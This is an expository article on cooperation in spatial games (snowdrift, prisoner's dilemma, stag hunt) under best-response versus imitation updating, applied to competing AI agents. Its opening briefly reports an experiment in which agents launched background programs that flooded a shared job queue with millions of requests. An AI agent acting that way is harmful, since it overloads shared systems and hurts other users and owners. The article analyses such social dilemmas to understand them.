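# Local interaction and best-response updating as conditions for cooperation among competing AI agents

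## The games, the update rules and the question about AI agents

An AI agent is a program, now usually run on a large language model, that acts for someone by doing things like writing messages, making purchases or running code. These agents increasingly deal with agents that work for other people. In *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, Hylak (2026) relays the case of a user who had their personal agent ask their sister's agent for her Netflix code. The setting here involves rival firms instead of siblings. Many agents each serve an owner who competes with the other owners, each agent deals with only a handful of others, and nobody controls the whole system. The question is whether agents in that position will give something up to benefit one another, and what determines whether they do.

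In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. Lacking any other way to coordinate, the agents started background programs that polled the system 30 times a second, and in one run they sent 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. An agent that polls more often may get its own jobs through sooner, but when all the agents do it, hardly any jobs get through. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard term "social dilemmas" for situations in which selfish incentives diverge from the collective good, and points out that aligning each agent with its own owner will not prevent conflict if the owners want different things.

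Game theorists have studied a simplified version of this problem since the early 1990s. They put simple players on a network, have each one play a two-person game with its neighbours, give them all the same rule for changing their moves, and see how much cooperation survives. In 2005 Sysi-Aho, Saramäki and colleagues reported in *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents* that when players on a grid respond only to their neighbours' last moves, some cooperation survives however strong the temptation to defect. This result is for the snowdrift game, which is easy to confuse with the better-known prisoner's dilemma, and for one particular update rule. Any argument that extends it to AI agents has to get both the game and the rule right first.

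### Three games

In each game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate, which means bearing a cost that benefits others, or to defect, which means avoiding the cost and taking what others provide. Four payoffs define the game: T for defecting on a cooperator, R for each player when both cooperate, S for cooperating with a defector, and P for each player when both defect. The tables below show the row player's payoffs.

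The prisoner's dilemma has T above R above P above S. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, use these numbers:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Defecting gives a player a payoff of 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who each act in their own interest therefore end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

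The snowdrift game, also called chicken or hawk-dove, has T above R above S above P. Two drivers sit in their cars on either side of a snowdrift that blocks the road. Getting home is worth *b* to each, and clearing the road costs *c* in labour, which is less than *b*. If both shovel, they split the work and each nets *b* − *c*/2. A driver who shovels alone nets *b* − *c*, while the other stays warm and collects the full *b*. If nobody shovels, nobody gets home. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 4 the payoffs come out as follows:

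| Snowdrift game | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 1 |
| Defect | T = 5 | P = 0 |

The only change from the first table is that the 0 and the 1 in the right-hand column have swapped places. This reverses the best reply to a defector, because shovelling alone (1) now beats spending the night in the car (0). The best reply is now always the opposite of what the other player does, so some cooperation can survive on self-interest alone. The agents in the job queue are in a snowdrift game if, when all the others are flooding the system, an agent that holds back still leaves its owner better off than one that joins in. If holding back leaves the owner worse off, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

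The strength of the incentive to defect in the snowdrift game depends on the gain from exploiting a cooperator (T − R) and the gain from cooperating when the other player defects (S − P). Sysi-Aho and colleagues combine these into the temptation *r* = (T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P)), which runs from 0 to 1. For the payoffs in the table above, *r* is 2 / (2 + 1), or two thirds.

The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, though either can catch hares alone. Here R is above T, and P is above S:

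| Stag hunt | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 5 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 4 | P = 2 |

In the stag hunt, a player's best reply is to match the other player's choice. Both do best when both cooperate, but a cooperator whose partner defects gets nothing, whereas a defector always gets at least 2. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect expects 2.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, and so defects. The obstacle to cooperation in this game is doubt about the partner, since nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator.

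### Grids and crowds

With more than two players, it matters who plays whom. An interaction graph is a network whose nodes are the agents and whose links join agents that affect each other's payoffs. An agent's degree is its number of links. Sysi-Aho and colleagues used a lattice, a regular grid with one player on each square. Each player had four neighbours (north, east, south and west) in one version and eight, including the diagonals, in the other. The grid measured 100 by 100, with opposite edges joined so that no player was at a border. Each player chose one action, played it against all its neighbours at once, and added up the payoffs.

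Networks are usually compared with a well-mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to interact with everyone else. Each player then in effect faces the population average, as Roca and colleagues put it, and cooperators gain nothing from being next to one another. In the standard model of a well-mixed population, an action spreads when it has a higher payoff than the alternative. With the numbers above, cooperation dies out in the prisoner's dilemma. In the snowdrift game, the share of cooperators settles at 1 − *r*, here one third, from almost any starting point. In the stag hunt, everyone ends up cooperating if more than two thirds cooperate at the start, and nobody does if fewer do. A network promotes cooperation only if it raises cooperation above these levels, so a lattice on which one third of snowdrift players end up cooperating has not promoted it.

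### Two ways to revise

The model also needs an update rule, which determines how players change their actions. The players of Sysi-Aho and colleagues follow myopic best response, meaning that each assumes its neighbours will repeat their last actions and chooses the action with the highest payoff against those. It does not remember earlier actions or try to predict how the neighbours will react. In the snowdrift game, this rule produces a threshold. A player with *n* neighbours, of whom *k* cooperate, gets *k*T + (*n* − *k*)P by defecting and *k*R + (*n* − *k*)S by cooperating. Defecting therefore gives the higher payoff when the cooperating share *k*/*n* is above 1 − *r*, and cooperating does when it is below. With eight neighbours and *r* at two thirds, a player cooperates if at most two neighbours do and defects otherwise. The prisoner's dilemma has no such threshold, because defecting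 is always the best response.

An imitator looks at what its neighbours earned and copies one who did better. The best-known version comes from a 1992 model by Martin Nowak and Robert May. As Szabó and Fáth (2007) describe it in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, each player adopts the action of whichever player in its neighbourhood, itself included, earned the most in the last round. Under the replicator rule, a gentler version, a player picks one neighbour at random and, if that neighbour earned more, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference in earnings. An imitator needs no payoff table or understanding of the game, while a best responder needs to know its own payoff table and its neighbours' actions, but not their earnings.

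The two rules can send a player in the same position in opposite directions. Take the snowdrift payoffs above, eight neighbours, and a patch of the lattice where all nine players defected in the last round (D marks a defector):

```
D  D  D
D  D  D
D  D  D
```

The player in the centre now revises its action. A best responder works out that defecting again will earn 8 × 0 = 0 and cooperating will earn 8 × 1 = 8, so it cooperates. An imitator sees only defectors, so it keeps defecting. *Promotion of cooperation on networks?* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) calls best response an innovative rule because it can bring back an action that has died out, which imitation cannot. In the prisoner's dilemma, a best responder among eight cooperators defects, because defecting earns 40 and cooperating earns 24, while an imitator that has been cooperating has no defector to copy and keeps cooperating.

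Now suppose the player in the centre cooperated in the last round and its eight neighbours defected. A best responder cooperates again, since its neighbours' actions are the same as before. An imitator's move now also depends on players outside the patch. The player in the centre earned 8. A neighbour with no other cooperator beside it earned 5, all from the centre, and if every neighbour is like that, the imitator keeps cooperating. But if a neighbour also touches one cooperator outside the patch, that neighbour earned 10 and the imitator switches to defection. *Evolutionary Games on Graphs and Discrete Dynamical Systems* (2014) describes this as a dependency radius of 2, meaning that an imitator's next move depends on players two steps away, whereas a best responder's depends only on those next to it.

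The last ingredient is timing. Under synchronous updating, all players revise at the same moment; under asynchronous updating, they revise one at a time. The same update rule can be used with either. In *Best Response Games on Regular Graphs* (2013), players choose their best responses simultaneously, while in the model of Sysi-Aho and colleagues they take turns in random order. Timing matters, for example, when best responders in the snowdrift game fill the lattice and all start by defecting. If they revise together, each sees eight defectors and switches to cooperation, then sees eight cooperators in the next round and switches back, and the cycle repeats forever. If they take turns, the early movers cooperate, later players see this, and a player whose neighbours already include three cooperators keeps defecting.

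### What the lattice model takes for granted

The lattice result depends on six assumptions about the players and their network, in addition to the game and the update rule. For each assumption to hold, a deployed language-model agent would have to meet a specific condition.

1. The graph is fixed and symmetric. Neighbours never change, and if one player's action affects another's payoff, the reverse is true as well. A purchasing agent would deal with the same few suppliers' agents for as long as it ran, and could not drop one of them for a cheaper rival. Each of those agents could also help or hurt its owner, just as it could theirs. Hammond and colleagues use the term network rewiring for changes in who connects to whom.

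2. All players have the same degree. No agent would run a marketplace with ten thousand counterparties while the agents trading on it had three or four each.

3. A player takes one action towards all its neighbours. An agent would share its data with everyone it dealt with or with no one, and would have no means of being generous to a helpful partner while freezing out a stingy one.

4. Payoffs are known. The agent would have to know what each combination of actions is worth to its owner, and be able to tell whether a counterpart had in fact cooperated. Facing a single counterpart, it could manage with a ranking of the four outcomes. With several it has to add payoffs up, as in the threshold above, and for that it needs their sizes. An agent that imitated would need something else, a view of how well the other owners' agents were doing.

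5. There is no memory. The agent would decide on the latest moves alone, with no earlier exchanges in its context (the text the model has in front of it when it responds), no stored notes, and no record of how a counterpart had treated others. It would also have no thought for the future, so that the prospect of retaliation could not restrain it.

6. Players revise independently, so that one player's change of course does not bring others along with it. For two agents that run on the same model this is a demanding condition. According to Anthropic, all that tells one agent from another is its context, its scaffolding (the software around the model) and the model itself, and these would have to differ enough for the two to reach separate decisions. Taking turns would not guarantee it, because two agents can revise an hour apart and still go through the same reasoning.

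### Four views

Researchers disagree about what sustains cooperation in populations like these, and most of the disagreement comes from differences in the game, the update rule and the assumptions above. One view, based on work by Sysi-Aho and colleagues, is that self-interested players who respond only to their neighbours will sustain some cooperation in the snowdrift game at any level of temptation. Roca and colleagues hold that the network changes little for best responders, who mostly cooperate about as much as they would in a well-mixed population. Those who follow Nowak and May argue that networks do protect cooperation, even in the prisoner's dilemma, as long as players imitate, because clustered cooperators earn enough for others to copy them (network reciprocity). The fourth view is that the graph matters less than repetition, reputation and contracts, which give even a selfish player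 in a prisoner's dilemma a reason to cooperate when defecting now would end a partner's cooperation.

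## The case that self-interested neighbours keep some cooperation alive

In the snowdrift game, a player whose neighbours all defect earns more by cooperating, so self-interested players who best-respond to their neighbours cannot all settle on defection. This holds without memory or enforcement. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player whose neighbours all defect loses by switching to cooperation, so none of the results below carry over to it. It is harder to determine how much cooperation survives in the snowdrift game and which players give up payoff to sustain it.

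### How much cooperation a grid can hold

Suppose a player has *n* neighbours, of whom *k* cooperate. By defecting instead of cooperating, it gains T − R from each of the *k* cooperators and loses S − P from each of the *n* − *k* defectors. Defecting therefore gives the higher payoff when *k*(T − R) > (*n* − *k*)(S − P), so a best responder defects when *k*/*n* is above 1 − *r*. Sysi-Aho and colleagues express this as a threshold of *n*(1 − *r*) cooperating neighbours, and a player exactly at the threshold keeps its previous strategy.

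Since *k* is a whole number, small changes in the temptation usually don't change what a player does. With eight neighbours, the threshold is 1.92 when *r* is 0.76 and 1.12 when *r* is 0.86. In both cases a player cooperates if at most one neighbour does and defects otherwise. Behaviour stays the same from *r* = 6/8 to *r* = 7/8 and then changes abruptly. A plot of the share of cooperators against *r* is therefore a staircase, with steps at multiples of 1/8, or of 1/4 on a grid with four neighbours.

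The threshold also limits how many cooperators there can be once nobody wants to switch. Call their share of the population *F*. For each player, work out what fraction of its neighbours cooperate, and average this over the whole grid. The result is *F* again, because every cooperator is a neighbour of exactly *n* players. Now split the average into *x*, the typical fraction around cooperators, and *y*, the typical fraction around defectors:

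*F* = *Fx* + (1 − *F*)*y*.

At most a fraction 1 − *r* of a contented cooperator's neighbours cooperate, and at least that fraction of a contented defector's neighbours do. *F* is smallest, at (1 − *r*)/(2 − *r*), when *x* is 0 and *y* is 1 − *r*. It is largest, at 1/(1 + *r*), when *x* is 1 − *r* and *y* is 1.

These bounds are loose, and the lower one falls to zero as *r* approaches 1, so on their own they do not show that cooperation survives a strong temptation. It does survive, because a defector with no cooperating neighbour always switches. Once players stop switching, every defector must therefore have at least one cooperating neighbour, and each cooperator has at most *n* defecting neighbours. So for any *r* below 1, at least one player in *n* + 1 cooperates, which is a fifth of the population on the four-neighbour grid and a ninth on the eight-neighbour grid. This minimum falls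 as players get more neighbours, and it disappears in a large population where everyone meets everyone.

Sysi-Aho and colleagues also looked for tighter limits on the eight-neighbour grid. They tiled it with small repeating blocks in which every player is content, and recorded the lowest and highest shares of cooperators they found. Their lowest share for *r* between 6/8 and 7/8 is 2/9, but the table uses 1/5, which is also possible. The share is 1/5 when the cooperators sit a chess knight's move apart. This is a resting state in which no two cooperators touch and every defector touches exactly two.

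| Temptation *r* | Cooperates if at most this many of 8 neighbours do | Well-mixed share, 1 − *r* | General bounds | Limits with 8 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.44 to 0.83 | 0.67 to 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 to 0.56 | 0.20 to 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.51 | 0.11 to 0.25 |

At *r* = 0.2 the grid can at best match the well-mixed population. At *r* = 0.8 it can at worst match it.

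### What the simulations found

Sysi-Aho and colleagues then simulated the game on their grid of 100 by 100 players. Each player started as a cooperator or a defector with equal probability, though starting with more of either made little difference. In every round the players took turns in random order, and a player who would have earned more from the other action switched to it with probability *p*. Varying *p* from 1 down to 0.001 affected only how long the grid took to settle. For their main results they set *p* to 0.1, ran the game for 500 rounds, and averaged the share of cooperators over the next 500.

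With eight neighbours, the share of cooperators settled at about 0.7 for *r* = 0.2 and about 0.3 for *r* = 0.8. The well-mixed shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so the grid lowered cooperation when the temptation was weak and raised it when the temptation was strong. The two results mirror each other because the rule treats both actions alike and the game stays the same if "cooperate" and "defect" swap names and *r* becomes 1 − *r*. Roca and colleagues later reanalysed best response on networks and concluded that such departures from the well-mixed level are mostly small.

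Some cooperation persisted over the whole range of *r* on both versions of the grid. The share of cooperators rose and fell in the expected steps. It differed slightly between runs with the same *r*, but stayed constant within a run once it had settled. Random starts and random turns produced irregular patterns that differed from run to run, and the tidy repeating blocks never appeared. The patterns looked most disordered when *r* was near 0.5, where a player has about as many cooperating neighbours as defecting ones. Four cooperators can be arranged among eight neighbours in 70 ways, more than for any other number of cooperators.

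The paper misprints the payoff for mutual cooperation as R = *c* − *b*/2. It should be *b* − *c*/2, as in Doebeli and Hauert (2005), *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 2, the misprinted formula would make mutual cooperation worth −0.5, less than mutual defection. The misprint doesn't affect the simulations, because the players' choices depend on the payoffs only through *r*.

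### Why play comes to rest

The bounds describe resting states, but they do not guarantee that the players will reach one. When one player switches, its neighbours may become discontented and switch too, but these changes cannot continue forever if players update one at a time. The proof uses a potential, which *Games Played on Networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2015) defines as a function of everyone's actions. Whenever one player changes its action, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff.

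The snowdrift game on a network has the following potential:

Φ = (S − P) × (number of cooperator–defector links) + [(S − P) − (T − R)] × (number of cooperator–cooperator links).

To check it, let a defector with *k* cooperating neighbours switch to cooperation. Its *k* links to cooperators used to join a cooperator and a defector, and now join two cooperators. Its *n* − *k* links to defectors used to join two defectors, and now join a cooperator and a defector. The number of cooperator–defector links therefore changes by (*n* − *k*) − *k*, and the number of cooperator–cooperator links rises by *k*. Putting these into the formula, Φ changes by

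(S − P)(*n* − 2*k*) + [(S − P) − (T − R)]*k* = (S − P)(*n* − *k*) − (T − R)*k*.

The right-hand side is what the player gains by switching. For a switch in the other direction, all the signs flip.

Players switch only when they gain by it, so every switch raises Φ, and the population can never return to an arrangement it has left. There are only finitely many arrangements, so the switching has to stop.

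With payoffs T = 5, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, Φ is the number of cooperator–defector links minus the number of cooperator–cooperator links. A defector surrounded by eight defectors creates eight cooperator–defector links when it switches to cooperation, which raises both Φ and its own payoff by 8. A defector with three cooperating neighbours would add a net two cooperator–defector links and three cooperator–cooperator links by switching, changing Φ by 2 − 3 = −1. Its payoff would also fall by 1, from 15 to 14, so it keeps defecting.

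The proof works on any graph whose links run both ways, not just the grid, even if some players have many more neighbours than others. It does require players to move one at a time, because when neighbours switch together, each assumes the others will stay put, and Φ can fall.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2023) use a similar potential in *Networked Anti-Coordination Games Meet Graphical Dynamical Systems* to show how soon play must stop. Each player can have its own threshold, so the result covers owners who face different temptations. The total number of switches still cannot exceed three times the number of links. The eight-neighbour grid has 40,000 links, so its 10,000 players can make at most 120,000 switches, or 12 each on average.

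The guarantee can fail when a player who wants to match its neighbours interacts with one who wants to differ from them, because no potential then exists, according to *On games with coordinating and anti-coordinating agents* (2019). If those two are the only players, they have no resting state, since one of them always wants to change. A population in which some agents are in a snowdrift game and others in a stag hunt might therefore never settle. Qiu and colleagues also consider players who count their own last action along with their neighbours', as a driver choosing a lane might consider the one they are already in. Play can then go through cycles whose length grows exponentially with the number of players.

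Settling can also take a long time when contributions can vary in size. Misiak and Dziubiński (2026), in *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*, study agents who each choose an activity level between 0 and 1 and do less when their neighbours do more. On some graphs, an inactive agent becomes active after most of the network has nearly settled. Its neighbours adjust, and the network has to settle again around a new set of contributors. An agent deciding how much bandwidth to leave for others is closer to this model than to one with two actions.

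### A few poorly paid volunteers

The word "survival" can suggest more cooperation than there is. On the eight-neighbour grid at *r* = 0.95, with benefit *b* = 1, the cost *c* is about 0.974, because *r* = *c*/(2*b* − *c*). A player who shovels alone therefore loses nearly all the benefit of getting home. The payoffs are T = 1, R ≈ 0.513, S ≈ 0.026 and P = 0. The threshold is 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 cooperating neighbours, so a player cooperates only if none of its neighbours do.

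At rest, then, no two cooperators touch and every defector touches at least one. Each cooperator takes care of itself and at most eight defectors, so at least one player in nine cooperates. And since any two players in a 2-by-2 square touch, no such square can contain more than one cooperator, which limits the share to a quarter. Here are pieces of the sparsest pattern (left) and the densest (right):

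```
D D D D D D        C D C D C D
D C D D C D        D D D D D D
D D D D D D        C D C D C D
D D D D D D        D D D D D D
D C D D C D        C D C D C D
D D D D D D        D D D D D D
```

In both patterns a cooperator earns 8 × 0.026, or about 0.2. It still cooperates because all its neighbours defect, so defecting would earn it 0. Each defector earns 1 in the sparse pattern, where it has one cooperating neighbour, and defectors earn 2.7 on average in the dense pattern. The average over all players is about 0.9 in the sparse pattern and 2.1 in the dense one. If everyone cooperated, each player would earn 8 × 0.513, or about 4.1.

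Each link is a separate road with its own snowdrift. Clearing one is worth 2*b* − *c* to the two players together, whether one or both of them shovel. The shortfall from 4.1 therefore comes entirely from roads that nobody clears. The cooperators clear two ninths of the roads in the sparse pattern and half in the dense one.

In a well-mixed population, 5 percent of players would cooperate, and each player would expect to earn about 0.4 from eight random partners. The grid at least doubles the average payoff, but its cooperators earn half of what they would in a well-mixed population.

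Which players end up cooperating depends on the starting positions and the order in which they happen to move. If deployed agents behaved like this, competing owners in identical situations could earn very different amounts, and an owner who did badly would not have done anything wrong.

An owner in that position would have good reason to want an agent that looks further ahead. Suppose a cooperator in the sparse pattern stops cooperating and refuses to start again. None of its eight neighbours now has a cooperating neighbour, so the first of them to revise will cooperate, and the player that quit will earn at least 1 instead of 0.2. This does not work in the dense pattern, because every neighbour still has another cooperator next to it and so none of them switches. The irregular patterns that arise in practice may contain cooperators of both kinds. Cooperation would not die out if one player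 held out, since another would cooperate instead. But if many players held out at once, each waiting for another to give in, the argument for the floor would no longer apply, because it assumes that a defector with no cooperating neighbours switches as soon as its turn comes.

### The same pattern in public goods games

Economists have studied the same arrangement as a local public goods game, in which people decide whether to provide something that their neighbours can also use. Bramoullé and Kranton describe the best-shot version, where providing the good costs less than it is worth and a player needs only one provider, either themselves or a neighbour. A player's best reply is to provide the good if no neighbour does and to free ride otherwise. Snowdrift players with eight neighbours follow the same rule whenever *r* is above 7/8.

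The resting states of such a game correspond to what graph theory calls maximal independent sets. A maximal independent set is a group of nodes in which no two are linked and to which no other node can be added without breaking that rule, so every node outside the group is linked to at least one inside it. Bramoullé and Kranton show that in public goods games where a neighbour's contribution is a perfect substitute for one's own, every maximal independent set gives an equilibrium in which its members contribute and everybody else free rides. This result holds for two-way links, but one-way links need separate treatment, which *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks* (2025) attempts.

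A graph usually has many such sets, and they can differ greatly in size. Bramoullé and Kranton's example is a star, in which one central agent is linked to all the others and the others are not linked to each other. Either the central agent provides the good and the others free ride, or the others all provide it and the central agent free rides. With eight agents around the centre, the same graph and incentives can therefore produce either one contributor or eight. The number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of agents, so knowing the graph and the payoffs is not enough to predict who will contribute.

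Their earlier paper, *Public goods in networks* (2006), shows that every social network has an equilibrium of this sort, with some people contributing and others free riding. It also finds that a new link gives people access to more of the good but weakens their incentive to provide it themselves. Similarly, going from four neighbours to eight on the grid lowers the guaranteed share of cooperators from a fifth to a ninth.

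The best-shot game and the snowdrift game on a grid are similar in who contributes, but their payoffs differ. In the best-shot game, a provider does the work once, and a free rider benefits as much from one provider as from four. In the snowdrift game, a cooperator does work in its game with each neighbour, and a defector gets a separate benefit from each neighbour that cooperates. Which game better models a real agent depends on the task. If one agent publishes a cleaned-up data set that all its neighbours can use, the best-shot game is the better model.

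### Imitators on the same grid

A year before the best-response result, Hauert and Doebeli (2004) reported nearly the opposite. They put the snowdrift game on a square grid and let successful actions spread from neighbour to neighbour. In the version on EvoLudo, Hauert's collection of interactive tutorials, the update rule differs from the replicator rule only in that a player compares itself with all its neighbours at once instead of with one picked at random.

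Hauert and Doebeli expected the grid to help cooperators, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma, but it did so only when the cost of cooperating was small. Doebeli and Hauert recount that moderate costs pushed cooperation below the well-mixed level, and that cooperators died out at high costs. Their measure of cost relative to benefit, *c*/(2*b* − *c*), is the same quantity as *r*, so the results are directly comparable. According to EvoLudo, the qualitative finding holds for square, triangular and hexagonal grids, and for synchronous and asynchronous updating.

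The shape of the clusters explains why the snowdrift game differs from the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators survive in compact blocks, where most of them have mainly cooperators for neighbours. In the snowdrift game, where a player does best by doing the opposite of its neighbours, EvoLudo shows cooperators spreading in thin branches. These branches share a long border with the defectors, who gain more from the contact than the cooperators do.

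The example at *r* = 0.95 shows why the update rule matters. In either of the resting patterns above, each cooperator earns 0.2 and each of its neighbours earns at least 1. A best responder ignores its neighbours' earnings and compares its 0.2 with the 0 it would get by defecting, so it never switches. An imitator sees eight neighbours who all did better by defecting, and is likely to copy one on its first move. Its neighbours then lose their only cooperator, or one of several, and because they can copy only what they see around them, they may be unable to bring cooperation back.

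Sysi-Aho and colleagues concluded that a grid's effect on cooperation in the snowdrift game depends on how players revise their strategies. They also argued against assuming in advance that social and economic systems work by evolution-style copying. In their model, players see what their neighbours do but not what they earn, and changes on the grid represent players' decisions rather than generations replacing one another. Although competing firms' agents may not actually best-respond, this seems the more natural starting point for them, because an agent can often observe that a rival's agent shared its data or flooded a queue without learning what that was worth to the rival.

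### Later variants

Later work has mostly supported the result, though not always with players who follow the same rule. In *Memory-Based Snowdrift Game on Networks*, players draw on a memory of past rounds. On the eight-neighbour grid, they form patterns similar to those Sysi-Aho and colleagues found, and the share of cooperators again changes in steps. But when players remember only one round, the model does not reduce to the earlier one, and the share of cooperators swings widely.

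*Restoring spatial cooperation with myopic agents in a three-strategy social dilemma* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2023) adds a third strategy, the quasi-cooperator, who makes some effort but loses less to a defector than a full cooperator does. Full cooperators and defectors always face a prisoner's dilemma in this model, while quasi-cooperators and defectors can face a snowdrift game, depending on the payoffs. One set of runs varied the temptation to defect and compared imitators in a well-mixed population, imitators on a grid, and best responders on a grid. Cooperation did worst among the imitators on the grid, where both kinds of cooperator died out. Among the best responders, both kinds survived at every level of temptation. The researchers then checked 14,641 combinations of payoffs. When players imitated, defectors took over completely in more of these combinations on the grid than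 in the well-mixed population.

The contrast with imitation is convincing, but the survival of full cooperators among the best responders is weaker evidence than it looks, because these players make mistakes. The probability that a player makes a switch it is considering depends on the difference in payoffs, and even a switch that lowers its payoff has some chance of happening. For example, a defector with four defecting neighbours would lose 0.4 by becoming a full cooperator, but at the noise level that Lee and colleagues chose, it makes that switch about 31 percent of the time when the option comes up. Some full cooperators would therefore be around even if cooperating never gave a higher payoff. In the model of Sysi-Aho and colleagues, players never switch to an action with a lower payoff, so error can't explain the cooperators there.

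In *Neighborhood size effects on the evolution of cooperation under myopic dynamics*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2021) varied how far each player's neighbourhood reaches, using myopic players on a square grid and various two-player dilemmas. When the temptation is low, cooperators are spread evenly over the grid. Above a certain level of temptation, the grid divides into two interlocking sets of sites, one occupied mainly by cooperators and the other mainly by defectors. The researchers compare this pattern to an antiferromagnet, a material in which the magnetic moments of neighbouring atoms point in opposite directions, and say it can give the highest possible total payoff.

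The four-neighbour grid shows how that can be true in the snowdrift game. If cooperators take the white squares of a chessboard and defectors the black ones, all of a player's neighbours play the opposite strategy. Nobody wants to switch at any *r* between 0 and 1, and every road gets cleared. The total payoff is the same as if everyone cooperated, but at *r* = 0.95 each defector earns 4 and each cooperator about 0.1.

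## The case that the network changes little for best responders

Roca and colleagues repeated the 2005 simulations and got the same numbers, but drew a different conclusion. They argue that once players best-respond, the game determines how much they cooperate and the network hardly matters. They base this on a much wider comparison than Sysi-Aho and colleagues made, covering all the two-player games introduced above and many kinds of network.

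### Four games on six kinds of network

Roca and colleagues fixed R at 1 and P at 0, then varied T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1. These ranges form a square with a different game in each quarter. When T is above 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if S is negative and a snowdrift game if S is positive. When T is below 1, it is a stag hunt if S is negative. If S is positive, it is a "harmony game", in which cooperating is always the best reply.

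The players were placed on six kinds of network:

- lattices with four, six or eight neighbours
- random networks in which everyone has the same degree
- random networks in which degrees vary somewhat
- small-world networks, where a few random long-distance links supplement the local ones
- two kinds of scale-free network, where a few hubs have very many links

For comparison, the researchers modeled a well-mixed population as a complete graph, which links every player to every other. In each round, each player revised its action with probability 0.1. The starting share of cooperators was a third, a half or two thirds.

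When half the players started as cooperators, the final share of cooperators was practically the same on every network, both on average within each quarter and from game to game. The only exception was the snowdrift quarter, where the steps in the level of cooperation varied slightly, mostly with the average number of neighbours. Runs ten times as long, asynchronous updating and a revision probability of 0.01 all gave the same results. In their review of the field, Roca and colleagues conclude that best response suppresses the effect of population structure "with only one relevant exception", the stag hunt on lattices.

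### Why the averages agree

This seems to conflict with the 2005 result, in which the proportion of cooperators on the eight-neighbour lattice was about 0.1 lower than in a well-mixed population at *r* = 0.2 and about 0.1 higher at *r* = 0.8. Roca and colleagues found the same differences, but also found that they cancel out over the whole snowdrift quarter, so average cooperation there equals the well-mixed value.

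That cancellation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it would happen on any network. Replacing *r* with 1 − *r* swaps the values of S and T − 1, which makes the two games mirror images. If half the players start as cooperators, the expected shares of cooperators in the two games must add up to 1, so the differences that Sysi-Aho and colleagues found at *r* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.8 had to cancel.

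Every game in the snowdrift quarter has a partner of this kind, so the average over the quarter is one half whether the network is a lattice, a star or a complete graph. The same argument gives one half for the stag hunt quarter. Everyone ends up defecting in one of the remaining quarters and cooperating in the other, so all four averages can be worked out without a simulation.

The case for network independence must rest on comparisons of individual games. These give good evidence that different kinds of network produce similar results, but weaker evidence that they all match the well-mixed population, since the differences of 0.1 are real.

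### The prisoner's dilemma on any graph

In the prisoner's dilemma, the claim that the network doesn't matter holds exactly. A player with *k* cooperating neighbours out of *n* gains

*k*(T − R) + (*n* − *k*)(P − S)

by defecting instead of cooperating. Both brackets are positive, so defecting pays for every value of *k*. Each player therefore defects the first time it revises and never goes back. If 10,000 players start with 5,000 cooperators and each revises with probability 0.1 per round, the expected number of cooperators is below one after 100 rounds.

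Clustering doesn't help cooperation either, because the cooperators in the middle of a cluster have the most to gain from defecting. With the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a player with eight neighbors gains 8 by defecting rather than cooperating if they all defect, and 16 if they all cooperate.

The border with the snowdrift game, where S equals P, is an exception. There, a player whose neighbours all defect earns the same whether it cooperates or defects. Under the rule of Sysi-Aho and colleagues, an indifferent player keeps its current action, so a lone cooperator among defectors can survive. Szabó, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) used a noisier rule in *Ordering in spatial evolutionary games for pairwise collective strategy updates*. Under that rule, an indifferent player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and players sometimes switch to an action that lowers their payoff.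 On a four-neighbour lattice with S = P and a high T, about 23 percent of their players cooperated.

This cooperation depends on players losing nothing when they cooperate with a defector. At the noise level that Szabó and colleagues chose, a player with four defecting neighbours cooperates half the time when S = 0, 17 percent of the time when S = −0.1, and about 0.03 percent of the time when S = −0.5. Once S is negative, the only cooperators left are those who made a mistake. An agent would be in the border case, S = 0, if helping a defector did its owner no harm, for instance if it passed on information that a rival could not use against the owner.

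### Where the network does matter

In the stag hunt, a well-mixed population ends up cooperating only if the starting share of cooperators is above S/(S + T − 1). On a lattice, a player responds to the share among its own neighbours, which can be above this threshold in some places even when the overall share is below it.

Roca and colleagues illustrate this with S = −0.6 and T = 0.2, where the threshold is 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43. If a third of a well-mixed population cooperates at the start, everyone ends up defecting. They started with the same share of cooperators on a 100 by 100 lattice where each player had eight neighbours. Isolated cooperators soon disappeared, but some clusters survived, and in the run they show, these grew until everyone cooperated.

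Whether a cluster grows depends on the shape of its edge. The edge on the left is flat and the one on the right has a kink, with the two players at the kink in lower case:

```
C C D D        C C D D
C C D D        C C D D
C C D D        C C d D
C C D D        C C c D
C C D D        C C C D
C C D D        C C C D
```

A defector on the flat edge has three cooperating and five defecting neighbours. It earns 3T by defecting and 3 + 5S by cooperating, so it switches if S > 3(T − 1)/5. A cooperator on the flat edge has five cooperating and three defecting neighbours, so it switches if 5T > 5 + 3S, or S < 5(T − 1)/3. If S lies between these two values, neither player switches. For T = 0.2 the values are −0.48 and −1.33, so at S = −0.6 the flat edge stays where it is. Switching would lower the defector's payoff from 0.6 to 0 and the cooperator's from 3.2 to 1.

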